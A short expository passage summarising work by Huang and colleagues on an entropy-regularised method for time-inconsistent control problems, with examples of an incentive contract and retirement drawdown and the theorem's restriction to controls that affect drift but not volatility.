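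Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a worker choosing effort under an incentive contract and a retiree drawing down savings over an uncertain lifetime. Their theorem requires that actions affect the drift of the state but not its volatility, so it excludes the mean-variance investor, whose holding determines both. They report that earlier work had proved convergence for that investor only when the starting plan was close enough to the equilibrium. The entropy reward also changes the problem, because every self gives some probability to every action, even those clearly worse by the original criterion.
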